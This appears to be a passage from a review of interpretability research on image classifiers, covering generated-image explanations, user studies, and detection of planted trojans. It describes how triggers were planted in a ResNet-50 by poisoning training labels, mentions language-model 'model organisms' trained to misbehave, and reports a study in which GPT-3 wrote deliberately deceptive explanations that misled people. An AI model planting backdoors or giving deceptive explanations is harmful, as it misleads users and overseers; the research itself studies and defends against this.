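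The example also shows that the approach can mislead readers about what the classifier uses. For every value of β, nine out of ten pictures of water contain a bird, as in nature. The formula multiplies the probabilities of images with the same score by the same factor, so it preserves whatever usually accompanies the feature the classifier uses. Zhou and colleagues call a set of images faithful when it reaches the required average activation. These pictures meet that standard, but a reader would still conclude that the classifier uses birds.

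### The case against prompts

In this framework, DiffExplainer and DEXTER have a specific weakness, which is that they can reach only those distributions that some prompt produces. For any such distribution q with an average activation of at least m, the same algebra gives

KL(q‖p) ≥ KL(q_β‖p) + KL(q‖q_β)

The last term is the loss from using prompts. It is large when a unit responds to something that is hard to describe in words, such as a particular curve or mesh. The inequality doesn't determine its size for real units, but Zhou and colleagues accept that it is probably modest for class scores, since a class has a name. Their criticism therefore applies more to units inside a network than to DEXTER's reports on classes.

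Zhou and colleagues also object to adding a second goal to the optimisation, as DiffExplainer did in its comparison with Salient ImageNet, where it raised a class score along with a unit's activation. They generated images for one feature while pushing them increasingly strongly towards a description of a great white shark. The content of the images changed drastically, although they all activated the feature about equally (between 16.1 and 17.7). This is a fair warning, but it applies to priors as well, since a prior also affects which of the images with the same activation is produced.

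The paper's own method, EnergyDPS, has no prompt. At each denoising step, a diffusion model predicts the finished image, and EnergyDPS computes how to change the current noisy image so that the prediction activates the unit more. It then moves the noisy image slightly in that direction, with β setting the strength. Sampling exactly from q_β would require a correction that nobody knows how to compute in general, so EnergyDPS approximates it. It also switches the guidance off when the activation passes a cap. For both reasons, EnergyDPS doesn't sample exactly from the closest distribution described in the theorem.

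The DINOv3 images that raters found clearer than MACO's came from EnergyDPS. The same test on 100 random features also included DiffExplainer, and Zhou and colleagues adjusted each method to reach a similar activation:

| Method | Average activation | Image quality (QualiCLIP) | Clarity of shared meaning, human raters (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 16.5 | 0.42 | 1.92 |
| DiffExplainer | 15.3 | 0.33 | 1.95 |
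| EnergyDPS | 16.2 | 0.58 | 2.92 |

DiffExplainer activated the features nearly as strongly as the other methods, so the restriction to prompts didn't prevent high activations here. But people could seldom see what its images had in common. DEXTER, which has to use real words, did much worse on the one feature for which Zhou and colleagues report a result. Its best image reached an activation of 1.4, while other methods reached about 15.

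The prompts may not account for the whole gap between DiffExplainer and EnergyDPS, because the two methods also used different generators. DiffExplainer used Stable Diffusion, while EnergyDPS used a diffusion model trained on ImageNet, the same collection of photographs from which the features came. Zhou and colleagues consider the comparison conservative, because generators that work without a prompt usually fit their data less well. But a generator trained on ImageNet might make ImageNet features easier to recognise. Running both methods with the same generator would show how much of the gap is due to the prompts.

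Images made at a range of activations can show what the strongest images miss. For example, one feature seems to respond to a tennis court and ball. At lower activations, EnergyDPS produced green surfaces with painted lines, often without a ball. At higher activations, the images always included a ball, and the surroundings varied more. Someone who saw only the strongest images would probably have called it a tennis ball feature.

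Zhou and colleagues also changed the prior while keeping DINOv3 the same. They replaced the ImageNet generator with one trained only on 70,000 photographs of faces, and the quality score fell from 0.58 to 0.48. They conclude that a narrow prior can distort an explanation, and that readers should interpret every explanation relative to the prior behind it. The quality score can't show how the explanations were distorted. Finding that out would require raters to describe the same 100 features from both sets of images without knowing which generator had made them. If the two descriptions of a feature differed, at least one of them would partly reflect the generator.

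## Whether people can find a classifier's known flaws from generated images

To judge whether an explanation is right, researchers need to know what the classifier uses. They can build a flaw into a classifier, show people an explanation of the classifier, and ask what the flaw is. DEXTER returned words that fit the known biases of Waterbirds and CelebA classifiers, but the participants in its user study knew whether the training data contained a gender bias before they rated the reports. In the experiments described here, people had to work out for themselves what the classifier relied on.

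Researchers who plant a pattern in the training data also have to measure whether the trained model relies on it, because a network may not pick it up. They should count false alarms too, since someone who calls every feature of an image relevant will find every flaw.

### A classifier with an exact inverse

*Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) used an invertible classifier, in which each complete set of activations comes from exactly one image. Recovering an image from its activations therefore requires no outside prior to choose between candidates. *ECINN* (2021) had already used trained invertible networks to generate explanations of the networks' own decisions.

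An invertible network loses no information to ReLUs or subsampling. A typical layer splits its input into two halves, a and b, and computes

a′ = a

b′ = b · s(a) + t(a)

where s and t can be complicated networks, as long as s is never zero. Anyone who has a′ and b′ also has a, and can compute s(a) and t(a) and solve for b. To shrink the image, the network moves pixels into extra channels instead of discarding them.

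The network φ turns an image x into features z, and the score is w·z plus a constant. To show what would raise the score, Sixt and colleagues move the features along w and run the network backwards:

x̃ = φ⁻¹(z + αw)

The score rises by exactly α(w·w). The new image x̃ is a counterfactual, a version of the original that the classifier would score differently.

The inverted image does not depend on z alone, because the network sets some channels aside before it reaches z, and the inverse takes their values from the original image. Sixt and colleagues also trained the network both to classify its training images and to model them, and they credit the modelling with keeping the inverted images realistic. This bias toward realistic images is part of the classifier under study, whereas in DEXTER it comes from a separate generator.

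Even an exact inverse can mislead. Imagine images with only two properties, leg position ℓ and background colour c, and a network that computes

z₁ = ℓ, z₂ = c + 0.1ℓ

with a score equal to z₁. This network is invertible, and the background has no effect on the score. An image with ℓ = 0 and c = 0.5 has features (0, 0.5). Here w is (1, 0), so a step of α = 1 leads to (1, 0.5), and the only image with those features has ℓ = 1 and c = 0.4. The background has changed, although changing it alone would have done nothing.

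The features (1, 0.6) would have given the same score and left the background at 0.5. Moving along w is the shortest way in feature space to reach the new score. Choosing the shortest step determines which of many counterfactuals is produced, much as a prior determines which of many images is produced.

### Peekies and Stretchies

Sixt and colleagues generated pictures of two imaginary animals, Peeky and Stretchy, each built from eight blocks. One pair of legs is further in on a Peeky than on a Stretchy, but in a narrow range of positions between them, both labels are equally likely. In that range, Peekies were more often blue and Stretchies more often red, so colour helped the classifier. Outside that range, Peekies tended to have cubic blocks and Stretchies round ones, but shape added no information beyond the position of the legs. Background colour and posture were unrelated to the class.

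Each participant saw one of three explanations:

- rows of counterfactuals, running from a high Peeky score to a high Stretchy score
- a grid of 50 ordinary images in five columns, sorted by the classifier's score
- "concepts", which are sets of example images with highlighted regions, based on patterns that an algorithm found in the network's activations

The grid was the baseline because making one doesn't require an explanation method. Participants watched tutorial videos, passed comprehension tests and then marked five attributes as relevant or irrelevant, so guessing would give 50% correct answers. Sixt and colleagues kept the answers of 192 of the 240 people who completed the study. The second column of the table shows how often the classifier changed its prediction when only a given attribute changed, and the last three show the percentage of correct answers.

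| Attribute (correct answer) | Predictions changed | Counterfactuals | Grid | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position (relevant) | 41.7% | 100% | 85.9% | 45.8% |
| Animal colour (relevant) | 7.1% | 82.3% | 59.2% | 32.2% |
| Block shape (relevant) | 3.9% | 90.3% | 93.0% | 32.2% |
| Background (irrelevant) | 2.6% | 79.0% | 95.8% | 18.6% |
| Posture (irrelevant) | 2.3–3.6% | 71.0% | 70.4% | 32.2% |
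| Overall | | 84.5% | 80.8% | 32.2% |

Counterfactuals did not do significantly better than the grid overall. They helped people recognise that the legs and the colour mattered, but they also led more people to call the background relevant.

The backgrounds in the counterfactuals did change slightly, as in the two-number example. Sixt and colleagues trained another network to measure each attribute and found an average change of 0.045 for the background, compared with 0.662 for leg position. Of the 21 participants who mentioned the background change, 12 concluded that the background was relevant. Larger changes did not reliably indicate importance either. Shape changed more than colour (0.624 against 0.440) although the classifier relied more on colour, possibly because shape and leg position were correlated in the training images.

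People who saw the concepts did much worse than chance. About 81% called the background relevant, while only 46% called the legs relevant. Many expected the highlighting to cover all of a relevant feature and nothing else, but it often covered the whole animal, so it couldn't separate the animal's colour from its shape. In all three groups, some participants expected every image to fit a rule. After seeing a few blue Stretchies, they decided that colour couldn't matter and mostly missed the colour bias.

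Sixt and colleagues count posture as irrelevant, although bending the animal changed 3.6% of predictions, almost as many as changing the shape of its blocks. They count shape as relevant because it tends to push the score in one direction, while bending pushes it either way. A participant who called posture relevant was therefore right that it can affect a prediction, and wrong only in that its effect has no consistent direction. The study also excluded participants unevenly, with 9 of 80 excluded for the grid, 18 for counterfactuals and 21 for concepts. Some were excluded because their written answers showed serious misunderstandings, so the exclusions may have made the two more complicated explanations look slightly better than they are.

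The grid did well partly because its images contained the biases. If a classifier fails only on something absent from the available images, sorting those images by score will not reveal the problem.

### Triggers in an ImageNet classifier

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) studied flaws of this kind by planting 12 trojans in a ResNet-50. A trojan is a learned association between a specific trigger and a wrong answer.

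| Kind of trigger | The four triggers | Example | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch pasted into the image | Smiley emoji, clownfish, green star, strawberry | Any image with the smiley becomes "bullfrog" | 92–98% |
| Style applied to the whole image | Jaguar, elephant skin, jellybeans, wood grain | Any image in the elephant-skin style becomes "ice cream" | 82–100% |
| Object that occurs naturally in the image | Fork, apple, sandwich, donut | Any image with a fork becomes "cicada" | 31–43% |

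To plant the triggers, Casper and colleagues trained the network for two more passes through ImageNet, with wrong labels on a tiny share of the images. For a patch, they altered and relabelled one image in 3,000. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by 2.9 percentage points. Half of the patch and style triggers worked only on images of one class. Adding a strawberry made the network label a red wolf as a "goose", but did not change its labels for other animals.

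They compared seven existing image-synthesis methods. Four were forms of feature visualisation. These used either Olah's method or a small network that draws the image, and targeted either the wrong class's output unit or ten inner units that contribute to it. The fifth, TABOR, is a security tool for reconstructing triggers. The sixth optimises the pixels of a patch until the classifier chooses the wrong class when the patch is pasted into other images. The seventh does the same by adjusting the internal activations of an image generator, so its patches look more like objects.

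The seventh method did best on average, so Casper and colleagues developed two variants of it. One fine-tunes the generator itself and can produce many different patches. The other, SNAFUE, searches a collection of natural images for the ones whose activations are most similar to those of the synthetic patches. It then pastes these images into photographs and keeps the ones that fool the classifier most, so the reader sees real objects whose effect on the classifier has already been tested.

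A thousand people took part, 100 for each of the nine methods and 100 who saw the images from all nine together. For each trigger, participants saw ten images per method and chose from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) report in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* that the best single method led people to the right trigger 49% of the time. The most successful methods were the generator-based patches, SNAFUE, and the small drawing network applied to the output unit. Olah's method and TABOR showed no convincing success, and no method worked for style triggers. Visualising inner units worked less well than visualising the output, probably because a network uses many units together to detect a trigger, and each unit also responds to other things. Showing people all the images together gave the highest average, but not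 by a significant margin.

Multiple choice can also make a failed method look successful. TABOR's images for some styles were essentially noise, but Casper and colleagues suspect that the noise happened to resemble the correct option more than the others. In a stricter test, people would name the trigger without being given options. The synthesis methods were also given the class each trigger produced and, where relevant, the class of image it worked on. Someone auditing an unfamiliar classifier would have to search a thousand classes without knowing whether any of them had a trigger.

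Even so, synthetic images compare well with methods that mark important pixels as a way to find a trigger. In a separate experiment, Casper and colleagues gave 16 of those methods the easier task of locating the patch in images that already contained it. Most struggled to match an edge detector. Only occlusion beat it consistently. A few others beat it on average, but guided backpropagation and the deconvnet did not.

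### Newer generators

The organizers of the 2024 competition used the same network and asked for better methods. A team led by Jieun Yun set a new record with RFLA-Gen2, an improved version of the fine-tuned generator. The network also contained four secret triggers, all natural objects: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. For these, the entrants made the guesses themselves, using any method they chose.

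| Entry | What it produces | Secret triggers found |
|---|---|---|
| SNAFUE | Natural images that resemble synthetic patches | 1 of 4 |
| Prototype Generation | Images from activation maximisation with a very weak prior | 3 of 4 |
| FEUD | Synthetic patches that CLIP captions and a diffusion model redraws | 3 of 4 |
| TextCAVs | A ranked list of words, with no images | 4 of 4 |
| RFLA-Gen2 | Patches from a fine-tuned generator | 4 of 4 |

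FEUD made the most realistic images, but its developers guessed "basket" when the trigger was a carrot. TextCAVs, which produces no images, found every trigger. It learns a mapping from CLIP's embedding space to the classifier's activations and measures how sensitive the class score is to each word. Prototype Generation reports that maximising a class score tends to show the ordinary features of the class and hide the trigger. This makes sense, since an image can score very highly as a cicada without containing the fork that acts as the trigger.

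Both entries that found all four triggers compared the classifier with a clean one. TextCAVs looked for words that mattered to the model with the planted triggers but not to an ordinary ImageNet model, and RFLA-Gen2 looked for differences between the two models' predictions. This is a reasonable strategy when someone may have tampered with a known model. It is much less useful for flaws that arise in ordinary training, because another model trained on the same photographs will probably have learned the same flaws.

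*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) covers many more flaws, but uses an AI agent instead of human participants. Its benchmark contains 130 classifiers with 18 types of built-in flaw, such as a bird detector that gives birds higher scores when they are on beaches. The agent, SAIA, runs on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It proposes a hypothesis, generates and edits images to test it, and tries again if the classifier's scores don't match its predictions. SAIA predicted scores better than an agent that doesn't try again, and better than a method that only describes the highest-scoring images.

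SAIA had more trouble with classifiers that depended on two attributes. When a classifier required both together, such as a wooden bench on a beach, SAIA found both in four cases out of five. When either was enough, it found both in only one case out of five, probably because it stopped after finding the first.

Each of these classifiers combines an object detector with a second model that checks for the attribute, and the score drops if the attribute is missing. The flaw was therefore built in rather than learned. This makes the correct answer very clear, but it also makes the flaw a simple rule outside the detector, so the results provide little evidence about methods that invert internal activations, or about what people would have concluded from the same images.

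### Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

Casper and colleagues raise the main objection to their own test, which is that planting tends to create an unusually strong association, so a trigger may be much easier to find than an ordinary flaw. Their results suggest that how easily people find a trigger doesn't depend only on its strength. The style triggers fooled the classifier at least 82% of the time, but no method helped people find them. The natural objects fooled it less than half the time, yet by the end of the competition several methods had led people to all of them.

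How odd the flaw is may matter more. People notice a fork in a picture of a cicada because they don't expect it, and it is unlikely to come from the prior or from their own expectations, so a correct answer is good evidence that the image reflects the classifier. But flaws that arise in training usually involve things that belong together, such as cows and grass. A reader may overlook the grass because it looks normal, or assume that it matters to the classifier when it doesn't. The trigger test cannot detect the second mistake, because participants only have to pick out the true trigger. Sixt and colleagues did measure it by including irrelevant attributes, and the biases they studied also came from ordinary training on biased data, so the objection applies less to their study.

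An odd flaw can also be harder to find if the search starts from expectations. SAIA's explanations were less accurate for an apron detector biased toward men than for one biased toward women. Li and colleagues suspect that the language model's biases limit the hypotheses it generates.

In the competition report, Casper and colleagues reply that planted triggers offer "a basic sanity check". If planted flaws are easier to find than natural ones, a method that misses them is unlikely to do better in practice, though finding them doesn't show that it can find natural flaws. This defence is reasonable for forks and smileys but weaker for styles, since a method's failure to find a piggy bank made to look like jellybeans may be poor evidence of whether it can find more ordinary flaws.

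Research on language models suggests that how researchers plant a flaw also affects how easy it is to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to misbehave in a particular way. Comparing each one's activations with those of the original model could reveal what it had learned, even when the models were processing unrelated text. The paper describes these signals as artificially strong and recommends mixing as much unrelated data as possible into the training set. Casper and colleagues had in effect done this in 2023, since nearly all of their training images were ordinary.

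*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) trained the same behaviours into models in several ways. In most cases, some versions were substantially easier to interpret than others, and interpretability methods succeeded much less often than earlier work would suggest. The ranking of training techniques also varied with the behaviour, model and interpretability method, although one technique, called "integrated", often made the behaviour harder to find. A success rate from a single model with planted behaviours, such as the ResNet-50 with 12 triggers, may therefore depend heavily on how it was trained.

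*How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes comparing each planted model with the original to check that the planted model reliably shows the planted behaviour, keeps its general abilities, and has outputs and activations without obvious artificial signs. The fork trigger is rather weak on reliability, as it works about 31% of the time. But a flaw that appears only sometimes may be closer to what an auditor would face.

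Ordinary training can also produce triggers that nobody planted. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the results of a US intelligence research programme on detecting trojans. It calls these triggers "natural trojans" and reports that attackers could exploit them much like planted ones. Working backwards from the model to the trigger was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions, but the aim there was for software to detect a tampered model, not for a person to understand it.

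No list of these natural flaws exists to check findings against, but an intervention can confirm a suspected one. Casper and colleagues ran SNAFUE on an ordinary ResNet-18 and found, for example, that pasting a cat onto an envelope can make the classifier call the envelope a carton. They tried 5,000 pairs of classes that the network tends to confuse, and kept the ten most effective natural images for each. In 19.5% of pairs, the best of the ten changed the classifier's answer to the intended class at least half the time. A successful image doesn't always show which of its features the classifier responds to. The images that made the classifier mistake one breed of reddish dog for another shared brown fur, eyes, noses, blue backgrounds and green grass, and Casper and colleagues could not tell by looking which of these mattered.

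## Written justifications for bird identification and how readers respond to them

A sentence can name a feature that affects the classification, whereas a picture leaves people to work out which of its features do. Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016), in *Generating Visual Explanations*, built a system that identifies the bird in a photograph and adds a reason, such as "This is a Western Grebe because it has red eyes". Anyone can confirm from the photograph that the eyes are red, but this doesn't show that the classifier used the eyes.

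### How the system writes a reason

The photographs come from CUB, a collection of 11,788 images of 200 bird species. Hendricks and colleagues took image features from the second-to-last layer of a bird classifier with an accuracy of 84%. They passed these features and the predicted species to a recurrent network, which writes a sentence one word at a time, choosing each word based on the ones before it. The network learned to write from five descriptions of the bird in each photograph, which other researchers had collected from people.

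Training minimises, in essence,

L = −log p(w | I, C) − λ · E[p(C | w̃)]

where I is the photograph, C the species, w a human description and w̃ a sentence that the network writes itself. The first term rewards sentences like the human ones. The second rewards sentences from which a separate text classifier can tell the species, and λ sets its weight. "A white bird with grey wings" fits many species, so it earns little, while a rare trait such as a red eye earns more. DEXTER got around the missing gradient for word choices with the Gumbel-softmax, whereas this network samples whole sentences and makes each one more likely in proportion to its reward.

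This worked almost too well. The text classifier could tell the species from 59% of the network's sentences, but from only 22% of human descriptions it had not seen before. The network's sentences were therefore more typical of the species than what people wrote while looking at the bird. (The comparison flatters the network, which had trained to satisfy this same text classifier.)

Neither term of the formula measures how the bird classifier reached its answer, and the people who wrote the descriptions didn't know how it did. Hendricks and colleagues acknowledge this by calling their sentences justifications, which show that the visible evidence fits the answer, rather than introspection, which would explain how the model reached it. But the system puts the species name and the word "because" before each sentence, so many people will think the sentence explains how the classifier decided.

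### A cliff swallow with a red belly

Hendricks and colleagues gave the network a photograph of a cliff swallow with the correct label, and its description included a black crown, a brown wing and a white breast. When they changed the label to "painted bunting", the network described the same photograph as "a small bird with a red belly and a blue head", so those colours came from the label.

The label acts as a prior, which can help when, for instance, the image features leave it unclear whether a red patch is an eye or an eyebrow. The photograph also affects the sentence. A network that received only the label described every downy woodpecker as having a red spot on its head, while the full network left the spot out for a bird that didn't have one. But whenever the classifier names the wrong species, and the reader most needs a warning, the label pushes the sentence towards that species'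 traits.

Even if the bird really is a painted bunting with a visible red belly, the classifier may have relied on something else. The sentence depends on the image features and the predicted species, but not on the classifier weights that turned the features into the prediction. The imaginary waterbird classifier, with its score of 2x₂, uses only the water, while a second classifier with a score of 2x₁ would use only the beak. A photograph with both gives the same features, score and label in each case, so the network would write the same sentence for both classifiers. If that sentence were "because it has a long beak", it would be wrong about the first classifier.

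Two experienced bird watchers ranked sentences from five versions of the system for 91 photographs by how well each sentence explained the classification. The full network had the best average rank, 2.78, and the version that is not given the photograph came second, at 2.92. Random ordering would average 3. The experts therefore preferred the full network only slightly, and ranked sentences about the species in general nearly as high as sentences about the bird in the photograph. They were judging plausibility, because nothing they saw showed what the classifier used.

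### Checking phrases against the photograph

*Grounding Visual Explanations* (Hendricks, Hu and colleagues, 2018) addresses explanations that mention traits missing from the photograph. Its system samples 100 sentences from the earlier network and splits each into phrases such as "red beak" and "black face". A second model, trained on a different set of images, finds the region that best fits each phrase. A third model, the phrase-critic, combines the phrases, regions and fit scores into one score for each sentence. The system discards sentences that are not fluent and keeps the highest-scoring of the rest.

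To train the critic, Hendricks and colleagues took true descriptions and altered them, for example by turning a "yellow belly" into a "yellow beak". The loss for each pair is

max(0, S_false − S_true + 1)

which falls to zero once the true sentence scores at least one point more than the altered one.

Crowdworkers then checked the chosen sentences for 2,000 photographs. Every phrase was right in 62.0% of the critic's sentences, compared with 52.1% for the earlier network. (The paper's running text gives 59.7% and 51.5%.) The share of correct phrases rose only from 76.6% to 78.0%. The critic's sentences were more accurate, but more than a third still contained an error.

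Even a perfect critic would not make the sentences faithful, because it compares the words with the photograph and not with what the bird classifier used. It could even make them less faithful. In one failure that Hendricks and colleagues show, a bird with a black beak holds a red fruit, and the sentence mentions a red beak. If the classifier had made the same mistake, "red beak" would accurately describe its error. A better critic would remove the phrase because it doesn't match the bird, although someone looking for the classifier's errors would want to read it.

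The same objection applies to the system's statements about other species, such as that a crested auklet isn't a red-faced cormorant because it lacks a long flat bill. The system looks for traits in sentences about the cormorant and picks the one that fits the auklet's photograph worst. Nobody tested whether the classifier would change its answer if the auklet had a long flat bill. Sixt and colleagues' counterfactuals have problems, but they did come from running the classifier.

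### What readers did with bird sentences

An explanation can change how reliable a reader thinks the AI is (trust), how often the reader adopts its answer (agreement), and how accurate the reader's final decision is. It can also change how well the reader understands the model, which would show in predictions of what the model does with other inputs. A reader can score high on some of these measures and low on others. For example, someone who accepts every answer has perfect agreement and is exactly as accurate as the AI, but may understand nothing about it.

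*The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues, 2023) measured agreement and accuracy using sentences from a reimplementation of the 2016 system. The 136 participants, 83 of them classed as experts by a short test, each identified twelve birds, first alone and then with the AI's answer and an explanation. About half saw sentences, and the others saw the three training photographs whose classifier features were most similar to those of the bird in question. Both kinds of explanation came from an actual system, but the researchers selected the cases so that the AI was right half the time and its explanation was right half the time.

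Non-experts who saw sentences improved from about 6% correct to 46%, and experts from 48% to 57%. No group saw the AI's answer without an explanation, so the study can't show how much the explanations contributed to this improvement, but it can compare correct explanations with incorrect ones. When a non-expert started with a wrong answer and the AI was right, an incorrect sentence reduced the chance of switching to the AI's answer by 3 percentage points (p = 0.68), while incorrect example photographs reduced it by 26 points (p = 0.01). Non-experts' final accuracy was 49% with correct sentences and 43% with incorrect ones, compared with 49% and 37% for photographs.

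So people mostly ignored errors in the sentences, or failed to notice them. Readers need some knowledge of warblers to see that a grey head is wrong for a cerulean warbler, but anyone can see that three example photographs show three different birds.

To decide whether an explanation was correct, Morrison and colleagues compared sentences with a field guide's description of the predicted species, and counted a set of photographs as incorrect if at least two showed another species. Neither standard measures what the classifier used. A mixed set of photographs may well be the more faithful explanation, because it shows that the classifier's features don't clearly separate this bird from others. Experts seem to have benefited from seeing mixed sets, and to have been persuaded by three photographs that matched the AI's wrong answer. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own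 answer 57% of the time after "incorrect" photographs and only 29% of the time after "correct" ones.

### Agreement with wrong answers

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) included people who saw no explanations. It had 1,626 users and three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from a law school admission test. Each condition had about 100 people, and the AI was about as accurate as they were. For the reviews, some explanations came from LIME, a method that estimates which words influenced a model's prediction, and others were phrases that one of the researchers picked out. For the logic questions, all the explanations were short arguments that the researchers prepared, including arguments for wrong answers.

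People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence judged 89% of the beer reviews correctly, compared with 82% for people working alone and 84% for the AI. Adding LIME highlights for the predicted class gave 88%, not a significant difference (p = 0.24). Explanations also produced no significant gain in the other two tasks.

The average hides a change in behaviour. On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. If the AI is right with probability a, and an explanation adds g points of accuracy in those cases but costs ℓ points in the others, the overall change is

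Δ = a·g − (1 − a)·ℓ

When the AI is right in 84% of cases (a = 0.84), a one-point gain in readers' accuracy on those cases cancels a loss of more than five points on the cases where it is wrong. A study that reports only overall accuracy could therefore miss a large increase in agreement with wrong answers.

For book reviews, by contrast, explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the AI's mistakes were obvious on this task, so participants learned to rely on it less. This fits with how many participants reported ignoring its help.

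In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested people's agreement with model-generated visual explanations of bird classifiers. GradCAM and BagNet produce heatmaps, while ProtoPNet and ProtoTree match parts of the photograph to stored patches from training images. There were 950 participants, 50 in each of 19 studies. In some studies, participants saw one prediction and its explanation, without species names, and judged whether the prediction was correct.

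| Method | Correct predictions that people believed | Incorrect predictions that people believed |
|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% |

Participants believed more than half of the wrong predictions whichever method they saw. Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias. That may be right, but they had no group without explanations, because they reasoned that such a group would have had no basis for judging the predictions. Perhaps participants simply assume that a computer is usually right. The differences between the methods are easier to interpret. BagNet and ProtoPNet helped people somewhat to spot errors, while GradCAM and ProtoTree helped very little. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE hides the activation values and presents the stored patches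 differently from how prototype models use them, so the results for ProtoPNet and ProtoTree may be too pessimistic.

### Explanations made to mislead

Experimenters can also use explanations they know to be misleading. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) asked 1,192 people to rate news headlines or trivia statements from definitely false to definitely true. Participants could revise their ratings after seeing feedback from an AI. Half saw only a verdict of true or false, and the other half also saw a reason written by GPT-3, a language model from 2020. About half of the feedback was deceptive.

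Deceptive explanations increased belief in false headlines and reduced belief in true ones more than wrong verdicts without a reason did. They were also more persuasive than honest explanations. Neither a tendency to reflect before answering nor distrust of AI reliably protected people. Explanations were less convincing when their reasons didn't support the verdict.

This study is about belief in statements, not classifiers. Its explanations were close to a best case for the deceiver, because Danry and colleagues selected the most relevant ones from several attempts. The trivia items also deserve some caution, because one example in the paper counts it as true that an aircraft's black box is black and treats the explanation that it is bright orange as deceptive, although flight recorders are orange.

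A misleading reason can also accompany a correct answer. Cabitza and Natali (2024) gave people such combinations in logic puzzles and describe an "XAI halo effect", in which the misleading explanations influenced participants even though the advice was accurate. (XAI is short for explainable AI.)

Plausible explanations don't always persuade people. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people in *My, my, how can I resist you?* to guess whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest, with help from an AI. Its explanations were plausible but deliberately unfaithful, and people who saw them were less likely to follow the AI than people who saw none. Participants tended to stick with their own intuition. Most people have opinions about pop songs, and an explanation gives them specific reasons they can disagree with.

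### When explanations improved decisions

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, 2022) describes a maze experiment in which explanations helped. The AI proposed an answer for each maze, and for some participants it also highlighted the path. One in five answers was wrong. In hard mazes, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong answers, and an exploratory analysis found they were more accurate overall.

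A highlighted path through a hard maze helps because following it takes much less effort than solving the maze. It would help just as much if the AI had found the exit by a different method, so an explanation can improve decisions without being faithful. The bird sentences are only partly checkable in this way, because a reader can easily check whether the eye is red, but not whether a red eye is enough to identify the species.

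Explanations that show the evidence side by side may do better. *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (2022) reports that people became more accurate with explanations that match parts of one image to parts of another. Participants still struggled with lookalikes in the bird task, for example repeatedly failing to reject "Western gull" as the answer for a California gull.

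*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan and Marusich, 2020) found that an AI's prediction tended to make people more accurate, but found no conclusive evidence that explaining the prediction improved accuracy further. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), visual explanations significantly increased accuracy in one analysis (p = 0.018) but not in another (p = 0.673). Whether explanations help seems to depend a good deal on the task, particularly on how easily people can use them to catch a mistake.

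### After the AI has gone

Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Be Fooled*, studied how wrong explanations affect people once they work without AI support. The 160 participants, in four groups of 40, classified buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. They classified twelve buildings with support and then six without it, and then described each style in their own words. The AI's answers were always correct. GPT-4o wrote the explanations for the experiment, with instructions to give either the right features or features of the other two styles, so the explanations did not come from a classifier.

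| Support | Accuracy with support | Accuracy afterwards | Score for describing the styles | Trust in AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% | 46.3% |
| Answer only | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% | 44.7% |
| Answer and correct explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% | 48.8% |
| Answer and incorrect explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% | 47.1% |

While they had the AI's help, people shown incorrect explanations were 6.5 points less accurate than people shown correct ones (p = 0.021). The AI's answers were always right, so every error came from rejecting its advice. People shown incorrect explanations weren't significantly less accurate than people who saw only the answers.

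Spitzer and colleagues claim in their abstract that incorrect explanations also damaged people's ability to do the task later. The evidence for this is weak, and they report that the data did not support this hypothesis. Later accuracy was 9 points lower after incorrect explanations than after correct ones, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.085). Accuracy was only 2 points lower than after answers alone. In a further analysis, accuracy fell about as much when people lost incorrect explanations as when they lost bare answers.

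The descriptions of the styles give better support. People who had read incorrect explanations scored about 8 points lower than those who had seen only answers (p = 0.046 after correction for multiple comparisons), presumably because they had learned some of the wrong features. The difference between them and people who had read correct explanations was still not significant after correction (p = 0.104).

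### Trust and understanding

Trust hardly differed between any of the groups in that experiment, including those shown right and wrong explanations. People who had received no help from an AI gave ratings in the same range, and the paper reports no test of the differences. Its statement that explanations increase trust regardless of correctness therefore goes too far. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) reviews earlier studies and finds mixed results. Some incorrect explanations increased trust, while nonsensical ones could reduce it.

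People seem to value explanations. Participants in Kim and colleagues' studies said they would choose a model without explanations only if it were more accurate than one with them, by an average of 6.2 percentage points for low-risk uses and 10.9 for high-risk ones. In *Help Me Help the AI* (2022), an interview study about a bird identification app, participants praised some explanations for resembling human reasoning. That resemblance is a good description of plausibility, and the 2016 system's sentences would surely earn the same praise.

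A faithful explanation should improve people's understanding of the model, but these experiments measured that least. The participants who described Art Deco showed what they knew about architecture, not about GPT-4o. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* argues that earlier work has not established whether an explanation's correctness affects how well people understand an AI's decisions. It adds that images are poorly suited to testing this, because people's intuitions influence what they take from an explanation. For example, someone who already believes that grebes have red eyes will easily believe that the classifier uses their eye color.

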